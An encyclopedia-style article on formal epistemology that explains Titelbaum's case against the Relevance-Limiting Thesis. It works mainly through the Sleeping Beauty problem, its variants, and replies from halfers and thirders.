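# The Relevance-Limiting Thesis about self-locating belief

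## What does the Relevance-Limiting Thesis say, and who can accept it?

The Relevance-Limiting Thesis is the claim that rational people who learn only where they are, what time it is or who they are do not become more or less confident about what the world is like. In *The Relevance of Self-Locating Beliefs* (2008), Michael Titelbaum named the thesis and argued that it is false. The dispute belongs to formal epistemology, the branch of philosophy that uses probability theory to study belief. Most of the dispute concerns one puzzle, the Sleeping Beauty problem.

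### Credences and self-locating claims

A credence is a degree of belief, measured from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). People have credences in claims about the world, such as "the coin lands heads", which are true or false no matter who considers them or when. Philosophers call these claims non-self-locating, or uncentered. People also have credences in self-locating, or centered, claims, which are about their own position. Examples are "today is Monday" and "I am in London", which can be true for one person and false for another, or true today and false tomorrow.

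The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) introduces self-locating belief with a story by the philosopher John Perry. Perry followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realized that he was that shopper. He had believed all along that somebody was making a mess, but not that he himself was. In another of Perry's cases, an amnesiac lost in the Stanford library reads his own biography and a detailed account of the building. He learns a lot about the world this way, but he still cannot tell who or where he is.

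Under conditionalization, the standard rule for changing credences, a person's new credence in a claim should equal their old credence in it conditional on everything they have learned since. In one of Titelbaum's examples, a woman knows that someone has thrown a fair die, and a loudspeaker announces that it came up odd. Before the announcement, her credence was 1/6 in a 3 and 1/2 in an odd result, so her new credence in a 3 should be 1/6 divided by 1/2, which is 1/3.

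Conditionalization never lowers a credence of 1. That is harmless for claims about how dice landed, whose truth doesn't change, but it causes trouble for claims about what time it is. Someone who is certain on Monday that today is Monday should be certain a day later that it is not, and conditionalizing cannot produce that change. So the rule needs some repair wherever beliefs about the present have to change as time passes. It is much less obvious whether updating those beliefs could ever give someone a reason to change their mind about a coin toss.

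### The thesis and the intuition behind it

Someone who learns the time usually learns other things too. Titelbaum imagines a passenger on a long flight who is unsure when the plane will land. If she finds out, still in the air, that it is 6 p.m., she can infer that the plane will land after 6 p.m., which is a fact about the world, and she may reasonably become more confident that the crew will serve dinner. This is consistent with the thesis, because Titelbaum counts whatever the passenger can infer from the time as part of what she has learned, so she has learned more than her own location in time.

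His example of a pure case is a woman alone in the dark, with the phone unplugged, watching a movie she has seen a hundred times and knows by heart. She is certain in advance of every experience she will have. As the film runs, she learns that time has passed and that this scene is the one playing now, but she can draw no new conclusion about the world from this. It seems that her other credences should stay the same.

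The thesis generalizes from her to everyone. As Titelbaum states it, a person "who learns only self-locating information" would always be irrational to change her credence in any claim about the world because of it. The word "only" exempts the airline passenger. The thesis is easy to attack because it is a universal claim, which a single counterexample would refute.

Philosophers usually explain the appeal of this idea in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might be. A person divides her credence among many such worlds. When she learns a new fact about the world, she rules some of them out and shifts their credence to the rest. The woman on her couch rules out none, because she has only moved along within whichever world is hers. It is hard to see why that should shift her credence from one world to another. The thought is that if information cannot rule out any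 world, it should not have subtler effects on her credence in those worlds either.

That last step is open to doubt. A world usually contains several positions that a person might, for all she knows, occupy, and her credence in the world is the sum of her credences in those positions. Learning her location can eliminate some of the positions in one world and none in another, while leaving both worlds possible. This raises the question of whether the first world should lose credence to the second. The film example does not resolve this, because the viewer always knows which minute she has reached. A test case needs someone who has lost track of where she is, and whose possible positions differ in number from world to world.

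### Sleeping Beauty

On Sunday, researchers tell Beauty how their experiment will work. They will put her to sleep that night and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they will wake her briefly on Monday, then put her back to sleep until the experiment is over. If it lands tails, they will wake her briefly on Monday, put her back to sleep, erase her memory of that awakening, and wake her again on Tuesday. When Beauty wakes up, she cannot tell whether it is Monday or Tuesday. How confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

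The puzzle bears on the thesis only if Beauty learns nothing non-self-locating when she wakes. Titelbaum therefore stipulates that the two awakenings feel exactly alike, and that Beauty stays in one room, which she studies closely enough on Sunday that nothing about it surprises her on Monday. So on Sunday she is already certain that she will wake up at least once in that room, feeling that way.

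When Beauty wakes, she could be in any of three situations: heads and Monday (H1), tails and Monday (T1), or tails and Tuesday (T2). Elga (2000) argues in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* that she should give each a credence of 1/3. Suppose first that, just after waking, she learns that the coin landed tails. She is then in T1 or T2. The two feel the same and belong to the same possible world, so she should now give them equal credence. Her credences in them can be equal now only if they were equal before she learned about the coin, so P(T1) = P(T2).

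Suppose instead that Beauty learns it is Monday, which leaves H1 and T1. The researchers wake her on Monday whatever happens, so they could toss the fair coin on Monday night, after she learns this. Elga's argument uses the Principal Principle, the rule that credence in an outcome should match its known objective chance unless one has evidence about the result. Once she learns it is Monday, her credence in heads should therefore be 1/2, which requires P(H1) = P(T1). The three credences are then equal and sum to 1, so P(H1), her credence in heads on waking, is 1/3.

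Beauty's credence in heads was 1/2 on Sunday, and Elga argues that it should be 1/3 when she wakes. He agrees that she has received no new information, in the sense of evidence that rules out a possible world, and that nothing has yet gone wrong with her memory on Monday morning. In his view, the date has become relevant to the coin toss. On Sunday the time of day made no difference to her credence in heads. When she wakes, her credence in heads is 1/2 on the supposition that it is Monday and 0 on the supposition that it is Tuesday, and she gives Monday a credence of 2/3. The weighted average is 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 0 = 1/3. The Relevance-Limiting Thesis prohibits this kind of belief change, which Elga defended eight years before the thesis was named.

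David Lewis replied to Elga in 2001, starting from Beauty's credence in heads on Sunday, which was 1/2. Only new relevant evidence should change it. On waking, she gains only the self-locating evidence that today is Monday or Tuesday, which Lewis holds is not relevant to the coin. So her credence in heads is still 1/2. Lewis also treats T1 and T2 as equally likely, so each gets 1/4.

The trouble comes when the researchers tell her, later on Monday, that it is Monday. T2 drops out, and by conditionalization

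P(heads | Monday) = P(H1) / (P(H1) + P(T1)) = (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3.

Beauty is now twice as confident in heads as in tails, even though the coin is fair and may not have been tossed yet. Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, calls this result a bitter pill, and many philosophers reject it. Lewis replies that the Principal Principle does not constrain her credence here, because she has evidence about the future, "namely that she is not now in it".

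Darren Bradley (2007), in *Bayesianism and Self-Locating Beliefs*, explains why learning that it is Monday should raise Beauty's credence in heads. Had she learned that it was Tuesday, her credence in heads would have dropped to 0. Her credence on waking is a weighted average of what it would be after each of the two announcements, so if "Tuesday" would lower it, "Monday" has to raise it. The size of the increase depends on *q*, her credence that it is Monday if the coin lands tails. If she starts at 1/2, her credence in heads after learning that it is Monday is 1/(1 + *q*), which is 1/2 if *q* is 1, 1 if *q* is 0, and Lewis's 2/3 if *q* is 1/2. This argument is compatible with both Lewis's view and Elga's, since Elga's Beauty also becomes more confident of heads on learning that it is Monday, going from 1/3 to 1/2.

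A third group holds that Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/2 both when she wakes and after she learns that it is Monday. Bostrom (2007), in *Sleeping beauty and self-location*, proposed an early version of this view as a "hybrid" that agrees with Lewis about the first credence and with Elga about the second. The averaging argument shows that Beauty cannot simply conditionalize on "today is Monday" if she is to have both credences, so this group needs a different updating rule.

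Elga's followers are called thirders, Lewis's are called Lewisian halfers, and those who stay at 1/2 throughout are called double halfers. Beauty's credence in heads on each view is as follows.

| Position | Sunday night | Monday, on waking | Monday, after learning the day | When the credence moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thirder | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | On waking and on learning the day |
| Lewisian halfer | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 | On learning the day |
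| Double halfer | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | Never |

Beauty learns only self-locating information at each step, because she knew on Sunday that she would wake on Monday and that the researchers would then tell her the day. Any change in her credence in heads along a row therefore violates the thesis. Thirders hold that it changes at both steps, and they accept that this violates the thesis. Only double halfers, who hold that it stays the same throughout, can accept the thesis.

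Lewis's row is surprising because people often take him to defend the thesis. Titelbaum notes that Lewis never explains why "today is Monday or Tuesday" is irrelevant to the coin. In conversation, Lewis's supporters most often explain that Beauty knew she would wake up, so her new evidence can bear only on her self-locating beliefs. This is essentially the Relevance-Limiting Thesis, and Lewis cannot use it, because on Monday night his Beauty learns a purely self-locating fact and raises her credence in heads from 1/2 to 2/3. Titelbaum credits Bradley with pointing this out to him. If Lewis is right that Beauty's credence in heads should not change when she wakes, some narrower principle has to explain why.

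### Bradley's narrower thesis

Bradley supplied one in a Stanford dissertation, which was written while Titelbaum was working on the same questions and responds to a manuscript of Titelbaum's paper. The dissertation begins with an example. You are at the start of a rollercoaster, point A, and can see the top of the loop, point B. You are certain that you will soon be there. When you arrive, you acquire a new belief, "I am at point B", but you never doubted that you would get there and were only waiting for the belief to become true. Bradley holds that a belief acquired in this way can never give you a reason to change your credence in a non-self-locating claim.

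Compare an insomniac who lies in the dark wondering what time it is. He knew he would be awake at 2 a.m., but he was unsure whether it was now 2 a.m., and he finds out when he looks at the clock. Bradley thinks he should conditionalize on this discovery in the ordinary way, and that his credences about the world may shift as a result.

Bradley calls what happens on the rollercoaster belief mutation. The belief changes because time passes, as when "today is hot" becomes "yesterday was hot" overnight. By the time of *Self-location is no problem for conditionalization* (Bradley 2011), he also had a name for the insomniac's case, belief discovery, in which someone learns where they are after being unsure. His later paper, *Self-Locating Belief and Updating on Learning*, gives a simple test for discovery: the person must be certain that the claim has not changed its truth-value over the period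 in question. "It is 2 a.m." was already true just before the insomniac looked at the clock, whereas "I am at point B" was false when the ride began.

Bradley gets the narrower thesis, which covers only mutation, by changing Titelbaum's wording in two places. He restricts the thesis to self-locating beliefs that the agent "is not uncertain about", which excludes the insomniac. He also extends it to agents who lose such beliefs as well as those who learn them. The extension matters because Beauty, unlike the rider on the first ride, loses such a belief. On Sunday she knew what day it was, but on waking she knows only that it is Monday or Tuesday. Bradley therefore adds a second ride, on which you know that your eyes will be shut at both point B and point C and that you won't be able to tell which of them you have reached. He concedes that losing this information about where you are makes a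 change in your other credences more plausible than it was on the first ride, but he still denies that they should change.

His reason comes from the philosophy of language. Following Perry, he separates what a person believes (the content) from the way she believes it (the role). Someone who thinks at nine "it is now 9 a.m." and an hour later "it was 9 a.m. an hour ago" has kept the same content but changed its role. Mutation works on roles, while conditionalization works on contents and so doesn't apply when no content has been gained. Lewis could not distinguish mutation from conditionalization in this way, because he had a single kind of belief where Perry has two components.

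A case by the philosopher Miriam Schoenfield, which Bradley discusses, suggests a reason to let discoveries count, apart from helping Lewis. Beauty will wake ten times, and each time she will meet either a fairy or a demon and then forget the meeting. If she was blessed at birth, she will meet a fairy on nine days and a demon on one. If she was cursed, she will meet a demon on nine days and a fairy on one. Her credence that she was blessed is 1/2. She wakes and sees a fairy. She was already certain that she would see a fairy on at least one day, so she has learned nothing non-self-locating, and under the strict thesis (Titelbaum's version) her credence would stay at 1/2. But a fairy today is nine times as likely if she was blessed, and both Schoenfield and Bradley think that she should become more confident that she was. Conditionalizing raises her credence to 9/10.

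This seems right, and it suggests that the strict thesis covers more cases than the intuition behind it supports. The woman watching her film undergoes only mutation, as she moves through a world whose every minute she could predict. A person who finds out which of several positions she already occupies has not moved, so the idea that movement within a world is irrelevant does not obviously apply to her.

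In the original puzzle, the distinction separates two steps that the strict thesis treats alike. Between Sunday and Monday morning, "today is Monday or Tuesday" goes from false to true, so Beauty's belief has mutated and her credence in heads should stay at 1/2. Between Monday morning and Monday night, "today is Monday" is true throughout. Beauty was unsure of it and then discovers it, so she conditionalizes, and her credence in heads rises to 2/3. Lewis gave the same numbers, and the distinction supplies a principle for them. Bradley says he is a halfer because he accepts the thesis in this form. *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality* (Schwarz 2025) defends the same numbers on other grounds.

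Double halfers can accept the narrower thesis too, since on their view Beauty never changes her credence in heads. Thirders still cannot, because they think her credence falls from 1/2 to 1/3 when she wakes, and according to Ackermans most published positions are thirder. Both versions of the thesis therefore depend on what Beauty's credence should be when she wakes on Monday, before she is told what day it is.

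## How does Titelbaum argue that the thesis is false?

Elga and Lewis disagreed about whether the Principal Principle applies to Beauty on Monday night, and neither had a general test for when it applies. Titelbaum therefore tries to refute the thesis without relying on the principle there. He looks for a rule for updating beliefs about the present, checks it against stories where the right answer is obvious, and then applies it to Beauty.

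### Losing a certainty

In one of these stories, Olga wakes up one morning to find her clock blinking "6 a.m." The blinking means the clock reset itself during the night, but she is certain it is no more than a few hours off. She goes back to sleep, and when she wakes again the clock is blinking "2 p.m." How confident should she be that it is now afternoon?

According to conditionalization, Olga's new credence in any claim should be her old credence in it conditional on what she has learned, which is that the clock now reads 2 p.m. But when she first woke up, she could see that the clock read 6 a.m., so her credence in "the clock now reads 2 p.m." was 0. Conditionalizing on that claim would mean dividing by 0, so the rule leaves all her new credences undefined.

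Beauty faces the same problem between Sunday night and Monday night, when she stops being certain that today is Sunday and becomes certain that it is Monday.

Titelbaum's first repair, Limited Conditionalization, is to conditionalize only when the person has lost no certainties since the earlier time. If C₁ is the set of claims she was certain of earlier and C₂ the set she is certain of later, the rule is:

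If C₁ ⊆ C₂, then P₂(x) = P₁(x | everything in C₂ that is not in C₁).

This avoids the bad result for Olga only because it doesn't apply to her. To get an answer, Titelbaum adds the Proper Expansion Principle. A model in his sense lists some sentences and some times, and specifies which of the sentences the person is certain of at each time. Suppose a larger model adds sentences to a smaller one. By this principle, the smaller model's results still hold in the larger one if, at each time, every added sentence has a match in the smaller one that the person is certain has the same truth-value. In symbols, for every sentence y in the larger model and every time t, the smaller model must contain a sentence x such that P_t(x ≡ y) = 1, where "x ≡ y" means that x and y are both true or both false. The matching sentence can be different at each time.

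Olga can meet this condition. On first waking, she is certain that "now" is the first time she wakes, and later she is certain that it is the second. Every sentence about "now" therefore has a match that doesn't mention "now", so a smaller model can leave the "now" sentences out. She loses no certainties in that model, so she can conditionalize. Her credence that it is afternoon the second time she wakes should equal her earlier credence in that claim, conditional on the clock's reading 2 p.m. the second time she wakes. Since she knows that this is the second time, this is also her credence that it is afternoon now. That seems right, because she could have asked herself, as she dozed off, how likely it was to be afternoon when she next woke if the clock then read 2 p.m., and she should give the same answer when she wakes and sees that reading.

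Titelbaum trusts the Proper Expansion Principle mainly because it works in stories like this one. He can also prove it from his other rules for cases in which the person loses no certainties. If she is certain throughout that Bruce Wayne is Batman, for instance, adding sentences about Bruce Wayne to a model that already has matching sentences about Batman changes nothing. He has no such proof for "today", which refers to different dates at different times, and Beauty's case depends on this part of the principle. He defends it by analogy, arguing that "today" is still only another name for a day the person can already identify.

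The framework gives the same result as the thesis in the case of the woman watching her film. She can always replace "now" with a description such as "the fortieth minute of the film", so the self-locating sentences are unnecessary and her credences about the world do not change. A counterexample requires someone who has no such description, and Beauty has none for "today" on Monday morning.

### Comparing Monday with Sunday

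Titelbaum avoids this problem by comparing Monday morning and Sunday night with a third time, Monday night, when the researchers have told Beauty what day it is. Let P₀ be her credences on Sunday night, P₁ her credences on waking on Monday, and P₂ her credences on Monday night.

Between Monday morning and Monday night, "today is Monday" does not change its truth-value. Beauty becomes certain of it without losing any certainty in the model, so Limited Conditionalization applies:

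P₂(heads) = P₁(heads | Monday) = P₁(heads and Monday) / P₁(Monday) = P₁(heads) / P₁(Monday).

The last step holds because Beauty is awake only on Monday if the coin lands heads. In the morning she is not certain that it is Monday, so P₁(Monday) is less than 1 and P₂(heads) is greater than P₁(heads).

Titelbaum uses the Proper Expansion Principle to compare Sunday night with Monday night. Beauty knows the day at both times, so "today is Monday" is equivalent for her to the contradiction "Sunday is Monday" on Sunday night and to the tautology "Monday is Monday" on Monday night. Any model already contains a contradiction and a tautology, so Titelbaum can drop the sentence, which leaves a smaller model with only "the coin lands heads". Beauty has learned nothing in this model, so P₂(heads) = P₀(heads).

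Her credence in heads is therefore lower on Monday morning than on Monday night, when it is the same as on Sunday night. So her credence should fall between Sunday night and Monday morning, although all she learns in between is self-locating. If this is right, the thesis is false.

The two results combine into P₁(heads) = P₀(heads) × P₁(Monday). If Beauty's credence in heads on Sunday is 1/2 and her credence on waking that it is Monday is 2/3, her credence in heads on waking is 1/3. If she were 90 percent confident that it was Monday, her credence in heads would be 0.45, which still violates the thesis. The argument doesn't use the Principal Principle, or any principle requiring Beauty to treat Monday and Tuesday as equally likely after tails.

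Titelbaum assumes, as Elga did, that expecting to learn later what day it is makes no difference to what Beauty should believe in the morning. Lewis accepts this and agrees that her credence in heads should rise when she hears that it is Monday, so he has to deny that it ends up at its Sunday value. Double halfers accept that her credence is the same on Sunday and on Monday night, so they have to deny that it should rise when she hears the day.

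Bostrom offers a reason for denying it. By Monday night Beauty has learned that it is Monday, but she has also learned "I have been told today that today is Monday". Her new credence in heads should be conditional on both claims, and Bostrom sees no reason why it should be higher than her credence that morning.

Titelbaum replies by adding Bostrom's sentence to the model. In the morning Beauty is certain that it is false, and at night she is certain that it is true, so it matches a contradiction in the morning and a tautology at night. By the Proper Expansion Principle, her credence in heads still rises. She knew that the researchers would tell her the day whenever she woke, so in his view the extra sentence records only that some time has passed. This is a good reply to someone who accepts the principle, but it will not persuade someone who doubts that passing time can be set aside in this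 way.

Another worry is that conditionalization can go wrong when people forget things, or merely suspect that they have, as in cases Frank Arntzenius has described. On Monday morning the researchers have not yet erased any of Beauty's memories, but she can't rule out that it is Tuesday and that they have. Titelbaum answers that conditionalization fails in such cases when forgetting, or the threat of it, makes someone lose a certainty. Beauty would have lost her certainties about "today" anyway, because a day has passed. The threat of memory loss only stops her from becoming certain that this is her first awakening.

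He also shows that the puzzle doesn't need memory loss. Suppose that after tails the researchers wake Beauty only once, but also make a perfect copy of her and wake it at the same time in an identical room. Beauty now doesn't know whether she is the original or the copy, so "I" causes the same trouble that "today" did. This version gives a halfer no new reason to lower her credence in heads, however. Bradley, for example, holds that people who know they have been duplicated should not change their credences about the world.

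### Technicolor Beauty

Titelbaum's other argument moves directly from Sunday night to Monday morning. In this version, Beauty has a friend on the research team who secretly rolls a fair die. If it comes up odd, the friend puts a red piece of paper in Beauty's room on Monday and a blue one on Tuesday. If it comes up even, the order is reversed. Beauty knows the plan, and she is sure to see the paper whenever she wakes.

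She wakes up and sees the red paper. She still doesn't know whether it is Monday or Tuesday, but she can now call today "the red paper day", a description she could have used on Sunday. She has learned that she wakes on the red paper day, which she wasn't certain of before.

| Coin | Monday's paper | Credence on Sunday | Does she wake on the red paper day? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Red | 1/4 | Yes, on Monday |
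| Heads | Blue | 1/4 | No |
| Tails | Red | 1/4 | Yes, on Monday |
| Tails | Blue | 1/4 | Yes, on Tuesday |

Seeing red rules out the second row. By Bayes's theorem, her new credence in heads is

(1/2 × 1/2) / (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2) = 1/3.

The 1/2s come from the coin and the die both being fair. Titelbaum uses the Principal Principle here only for Beauty's credences on Sunday, when nobody disputes that it applies.

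This is not yet a counterexample to the thesis, because "Beauty wakes on the red paper day" is a claim about the world. Titelbaum needs to show that Beauty's credence in heads should also be 1/3 in the original story, where there are no papers. He considers the moment after she wakes but before she sees the paper. Her arrangement with her friend has given her no evidence about the coin, so at that moment her credence in heads should be the same as in the original story. If she then sees red, it should be 1/3, and the same calculation gives 1/3 if she sees blue. Before she looks, she is certain that she will see one or the other, and her credence in heads conditional on each is 1/3, so her unconditional credence in heads must already be 1/3.

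Halpern's updating rule, which supports the thesis, breaks this link by giving 1/2 before she looks and 1/3 afterwards, whichever color she sees. Bradley objects to the calculation. He argues that Beauty's evidence includes how she learned that she wakes on the red paper day, which was by finding herself awake today. She could not have considered this evidence on Sunday, when "today" meant Sunday, so she can't conditionalize her Sunday credences on it.

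Bradley illustrates the point with cards. A coin toss determines whether Alice gets one card, which may be red or blue, or two cards, one of each color. She says that she has a red card. Her statement is evidence that she has two cards if she would always mention a red card when she had one, but not if she picked one of her cards at random and named its color. Bradley thinks that Beauty's situation is like the second case, because on any awakening she is as likely to see red as blue, however the coin landed.

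Titelbaum can agree with part of this, because his own argument implies that the color of the paper makes no difference once Beauty is awake. Her credence in heads is 1/3 before and after she looks. But they disagree about whether she may go back to her Sunday credences and conditionalize on waking on the red paper day *at some point*.

Schwarz gives a reason to be wary of that step in *Mike Titelbaum on Shifting and Sleeping Beauty*, a 2008 blog post. He imagines a theory on which each of us will have every humanly possible experience exactly once. Whatever you experience tomorrow, the theory implied that you would experience it at some point, and its rivals mostly did not. If you update as Technicolor Beauty does, every experience you have should make you more confident in this theory, which seems absurd. The objection counts against identifying the present by what one is experiencing.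 It does not affect Titelbaum's comparison of Sunday night with Monday night, since Beauty then knows the days by name.

### Kim's Wednesday

Namjoong Kim (2015) criticizes Titelbaum's whole framework in *Titelbaum's Theory of De Se Updating and Two Versions of Sleeping Beauty* ("de se" beliefs are beliefs about oneself and one's own position). In Kim's version of the story, Beauty also wakes on Wednesday, and she then knows what day it is. If the coin lands tails, she wakes three times, and the researchers erase her memory of Monday.

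Kim uses Wednesday instead of Monday night as the third time. The framework makes Beauty's credence in heads on Wednesday equal to her credence on Sunday. Kim then compares Monday morning with Wednesday, using a model without the sentence "today is Monday", and gets equal credences again. So Beauty's credence in heads on Monday morning equals her credence on Sunday, which is the halfer's answer. Kim argues that such a small change to the story cannot justify a different answer, and that Titelbaum's theory must therefore be wrong.

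Titelbaum replied that Kim's model leaves out a relevant sentence, "Today is Monday." On Monday morning Beauty is unsure whether that sentence is true, and Kim's model contains no sentence that she is certain has the same truth-value. Once the sentence is added, the Proper Expansion Principle no longer applies, and the larger model does not imply that her credences on Monday and Wednesday are equal. He holds that a result should not be trusted if it disappears when a relevant sentence is added. This rule is reasonable, because a model of a die roll that left out "the die came up odd" would imply that hearing that it did should not change anyone's credence in a 3.

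Kim worries that this reply could also undermine good results. In a simpler case, where Beauty knows on waking that it is Monday, adding "it is now 8 a.m. on Monday" also leaves the framework without an answer, though the hour seems irrelevant to the coin. But there, adding a matching sentence without "now", "Beauty wakes at 8 a.m. on Monday", recovers the answer. Titelbaum's 2008 paper recommends this kind of addition, but it isn't available in Kim's story because Beauty doesn't know which day it is.

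Titelbaum's later change to the framework does not solve Kim's problem either. After Sarah Moss found a counterexample to the Proper Expansion Principle, Titelbaum restricted the principle in his book *Quitting Certainties* (2013) to cases where the smaller model has no context-sensitive sentences. Kim points out that the smaller model in the Wednesday argument already meets this condition. The restriction may matter more for the reply to Bostrom, where the smaller model contains "today is Monday". That reply still works only if a sentence counts as context-insensitive when its truth-value stays fixed over the times being compared.

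The colored papers help explain why Beauty's credence can be 1/3 on Monday and 1/2 on Wednesday. Schwarz raised an early form of the Wednesday problem in 2008, and Titelbaum answered it in the comments with an example about dimming lights. The same reasoning works with the papers. On Wednesday, Beauty remembers only her last awakening. Suppose the paper was red. On Monday she knew she woke on the red paper day, and now she also knows that it was the last day she woke before Wednesday. This rules out tails with red on Monday, because then her last awakening would have been on Tuesday, with a blue paper. One heads case and one tails case remain, and her credence in heads returns to 1/2.

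The Wednesday case is a problem for some halfers too. Schwarz, in *The Wednesday Sleeping Beauty Problem*, considers 1/2 the intuitive answer but finds that one natural way of extending his halfer view gives 2/3. He doubts that the extension is right but is not sure how to derive 1/2 on every approach he considers.

### What a defender has to deny

Titelbaum's replies to Bostrom and Kim show that his framework is more consistent than they allege, but a defender of the thesis can still reject one of its principles. Someone who accepts the strict thesis must deny that Beauty should apply Limited Conditionalization when she learns that today is Monday. This blocks both arguments, because her credence in heads then need not rise on Monday night, and in the Technicolor story her credence before she looks at the paper need not match her credence after she sees either color.

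A Lewisian halfer who accepts Bradley's narrower thesis cannot object there, because on that view people should conditionalize on such discoveries. The halfer must instead reject the Proper Expansion Principle for the comparisons with Sunday, and so hold that Beauty should be more confident of heads on Monday night than she was on Sunday night, even though she knows what day it is on both nights and has learned nothing about the world in the meantime.

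## Can the thesis be defended, and at what cost?

A defender of the strict thesis needs another rule for updating Beauty's beliefs, in place of ordinary conditionalization.

### Updating whole worlds first

Joseph Halpern and Mark Tuttle published such a rule in 1993 as part of a model of knowledge and probability in computing systems. Halpern (2018) applies it to Beauty in *Sleeping Beauty Reconsidered*. The person first drops any possible world that her evidence rules out entirely and keeps the ratios among her credences in the rest. She then divides her credence in each remaining world among the positions in it that she might still occupy.

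Meacham (2008), in *Sleeping beauty and the dynamics of de se beliefs*, defends a similar rule, compartmentalized conditionalization. It starts from the credences a person ought to have with no evidence, instead of those she had a moment ago. In Meacham's example, a woman considers two worlds, A and B, equally likely. She might occupy either of two positions in each, so she gives each position a credence of 1/4. She then learns that she is not in one of the A positions. If she conditionalized over positions, the remaining three would get 1/3 each, and her credence in A would fall to 1/3. On Meacham's rule, her credence in A stays at 1/2, and the one remaining A position gets all of it.

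The strict thesis follows as a theorem. Purely self-locating information rules out no world, so the first step changes nothing, and the second only redistributes credence within each world. When Beauty wakes, H1 gets 1/2 and T1 and T2 share the other 1/2. When the researchers tell her that it is Monday, all of T2's share goes to T1, and her credence in heads stays at 1/2, as double halfers hold.

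The rule also fits the intuition behind the thesis. Meacham imagines someone watching an accurate clock. At 9:01 she replaces every position at which it is 9:00 with a new one. If she used only her initial credences in positions, the new positions might not get the same shares of her credence as the old ones, and her credences about what the world is like could change simply because a minute had passed. Meacham's rule prevents this because the passing of a minute doesn't rule out any world.

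Halpern adds a case that makes the thirder's reasoning look bad. A coin has a 0.99 chance of landing heads. Beauty will wake once if it lands heads and 9,900 times if it lands tails. By Elga's reasoning, she should be about 99 percent confident of tails when she wakes, although the night before she was nearly certain of heads and knew that she would wake either way. A thirder can accept this, because if the experiment ran many times, about 99 percent of her awakenings would follow tails. The result is still strange, and the Halpern-Tuttle rule avoids it.

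### Rationality at a single moment

Builes, in *Time-Slice Rationality and Self-Locating Belief*, defends the same credences on more general grounds. According to time-slice rationality, what a person should believe now does not depend directly on what she believed at other times, and she should treat her own past and future beliefs as she would anyone else's. If so, Titelbaum's comparison of Sunday with Monday fails, because it relies on the Proper Expansion Principle, which Titelbaum himself classes as a constraint on beliefs over time. Beauty may then keep her credence in heads at 1/2 throughout.

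Builes also has a positive argument, which concerns accuracy. Let *h* be Beauty's credence in heads, and measure its inaccuracy by its squared distance from the truth, which is (1 − *h*)² after heads and *h*² after tails. She holds this credence twice if the coin lands tails. If she wants to minimize her expected total inaccuracy over all her awakenings, she should minimize

1/2 × (1 − *h*)² + 1/2 × 2*h*²,

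which gives *h* = 1/3. If she averages over the awakenings in each world instead, the 2 disappears and the best value is 1/2.

To choose between them, Builes changes the story so that a perfect copy of Beauty wakes on Tuesday instead of Beauty herself. Her own total then includes only one awakening in either world, so minimizing it gives 1/2. The total therefore depends on whether the person who wakes on Tuesday is Beauty, and time-slice rationality excludes facts about personal identity. Such facts would also be odd evidence about the coin toss. If a surgeon replaced half of Beauty's body on Monday night, and she gave equal credence to its still being her on Tuesday, her credence in heads would be 5/12, and reading journal articles about personal identity could change it.

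Averaging avoids this problem. Generalizing it yields what the philosopher Rachael Briggs calls the Halfer Rule, under which we update beliefs about the world only on the non-self-locating part of the evidence. Builes notes that this rule is equivalent to Halpern's and Meacham's, so it also implies the strict thesis.

The weak point is the 1/2 in front of each term. A time-slice theorist should care about the accuracy of the belief she has now, and a thirder thinks the current awakening is more likely to be a tails awakening than a heads one. If Beauty has credence 1/3 in each of her three possible situations, the expected inaccuracy of her present belief is lowest at *h* = 1/3. Averaging within each world does not determine how much credence each world should get, which is what halfers and thirders disagree about.

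Schwarz draws the opposite conclusion from Builes. He holds that halfing is most plausible if there are genuine norms for belief over time, and that thirding follows if there are none. He thinks Beauty's evidence on Monday morning, taken by itself, supports 1/3. So time-slice rationality helps the strict thesis only if one already thinks her evidence supports 1/2.

### A fly in the room

The Halpern-Tuttle rule makes self-locating information irrelevant to the coin, but Titelbaum objects that it makes even trivial details relevant, such as a fly buzzing into the room or an experimenter's cough.

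Suppose that on any waking there is a probability *e* that a fly comes in, independently of the coin and of any other waking. After heads, the probability that Beauty wakes at some point to a fly is *e*. After tails there are two chances, so it is 1 − (1 − *e*)², or 2*e* − *e*². If she sees a fly, the rule gives

P(heads | a fly on some waking) = *e* / (*e* + 2*e* − *e*²) = 1/(3 − *e*).

For a fly with a 1 percent chance of appearing, this is about 0.334. The fly's absence is also evidence, with probability 1 − *e* on each waking, so seeing no fly gives a credence in heads of 1/(2 + *e*), or about 0.498. A real awakening has many such details. If Beauty notices ten, each with an independent probability of 1/2, the exact combination has a probability of 1/1,024, and her credence in heads is within about 0.0001 of 1/3. In practice, a double halfer who follows this rule will nearly agree with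 the thirder as soon as she has looked around.

None of this violates the thesis. "Beauty wakes at some point to a fly" is a claim about the world, and a defender can say that it is evidence for tails, since Beauty wakes twice if the coin lands tails, which makes a fly nearly twice as likely to turn up. But Beauty knows before she looks that her credence in heads will drop below 1/2 whatever she sees. This conflicts with the Reflection Principle, which says that someone who is certain what her credence will be tomorrow should already have that credence today, and it is hard to see why Beauty should wait until she sees the fly to lower hers.

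Schwarz offers a better answer. On Sunday, Beauty can ask how likely heads is if she hears an air conditioner humming *when she next wakes up*. The answer is 1/2, because her next awakening is a single event however the coin lands. Incidental details like the hum therefore don't change her credence in heads. But this is no longer the Halpern-Tuttle rule, and it has the awkward result that she would wake up certain that it was Monday, because her next awakening after Sunday is on Monday. Schwarz rejects this view, which he calls steadfast halfing, because after tails she would be just as certain on Tuesday that it was Monday.

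### Two coins

*A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule* (Conitzer 2015) describes a case in which the details are no longer trivial. Beauty wakes on both Monday and Tuesday, however the coins land, and as usual cannot tell the days apart. On Monday the researchers show her how one fair coin landed, and on Tuesday they show her another. When she wakes and sees heads, how confident should she be that the two coins landed the same way?

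The Halfer Rule gives her a credence of 1/3 that the coins match, whether she sees heads or tails. Seeing heads, for example, rules out only the world in which both coins landed tails. The rule gives the three remaining worlds credence 1/3 each, and the coins match in only one of them. Yet the obvious answer is 1/2, because one fair coin carries no information about whether another matches it. If the researchers tell her the day as well, two worlds remain and her credence goes back to 1/2.

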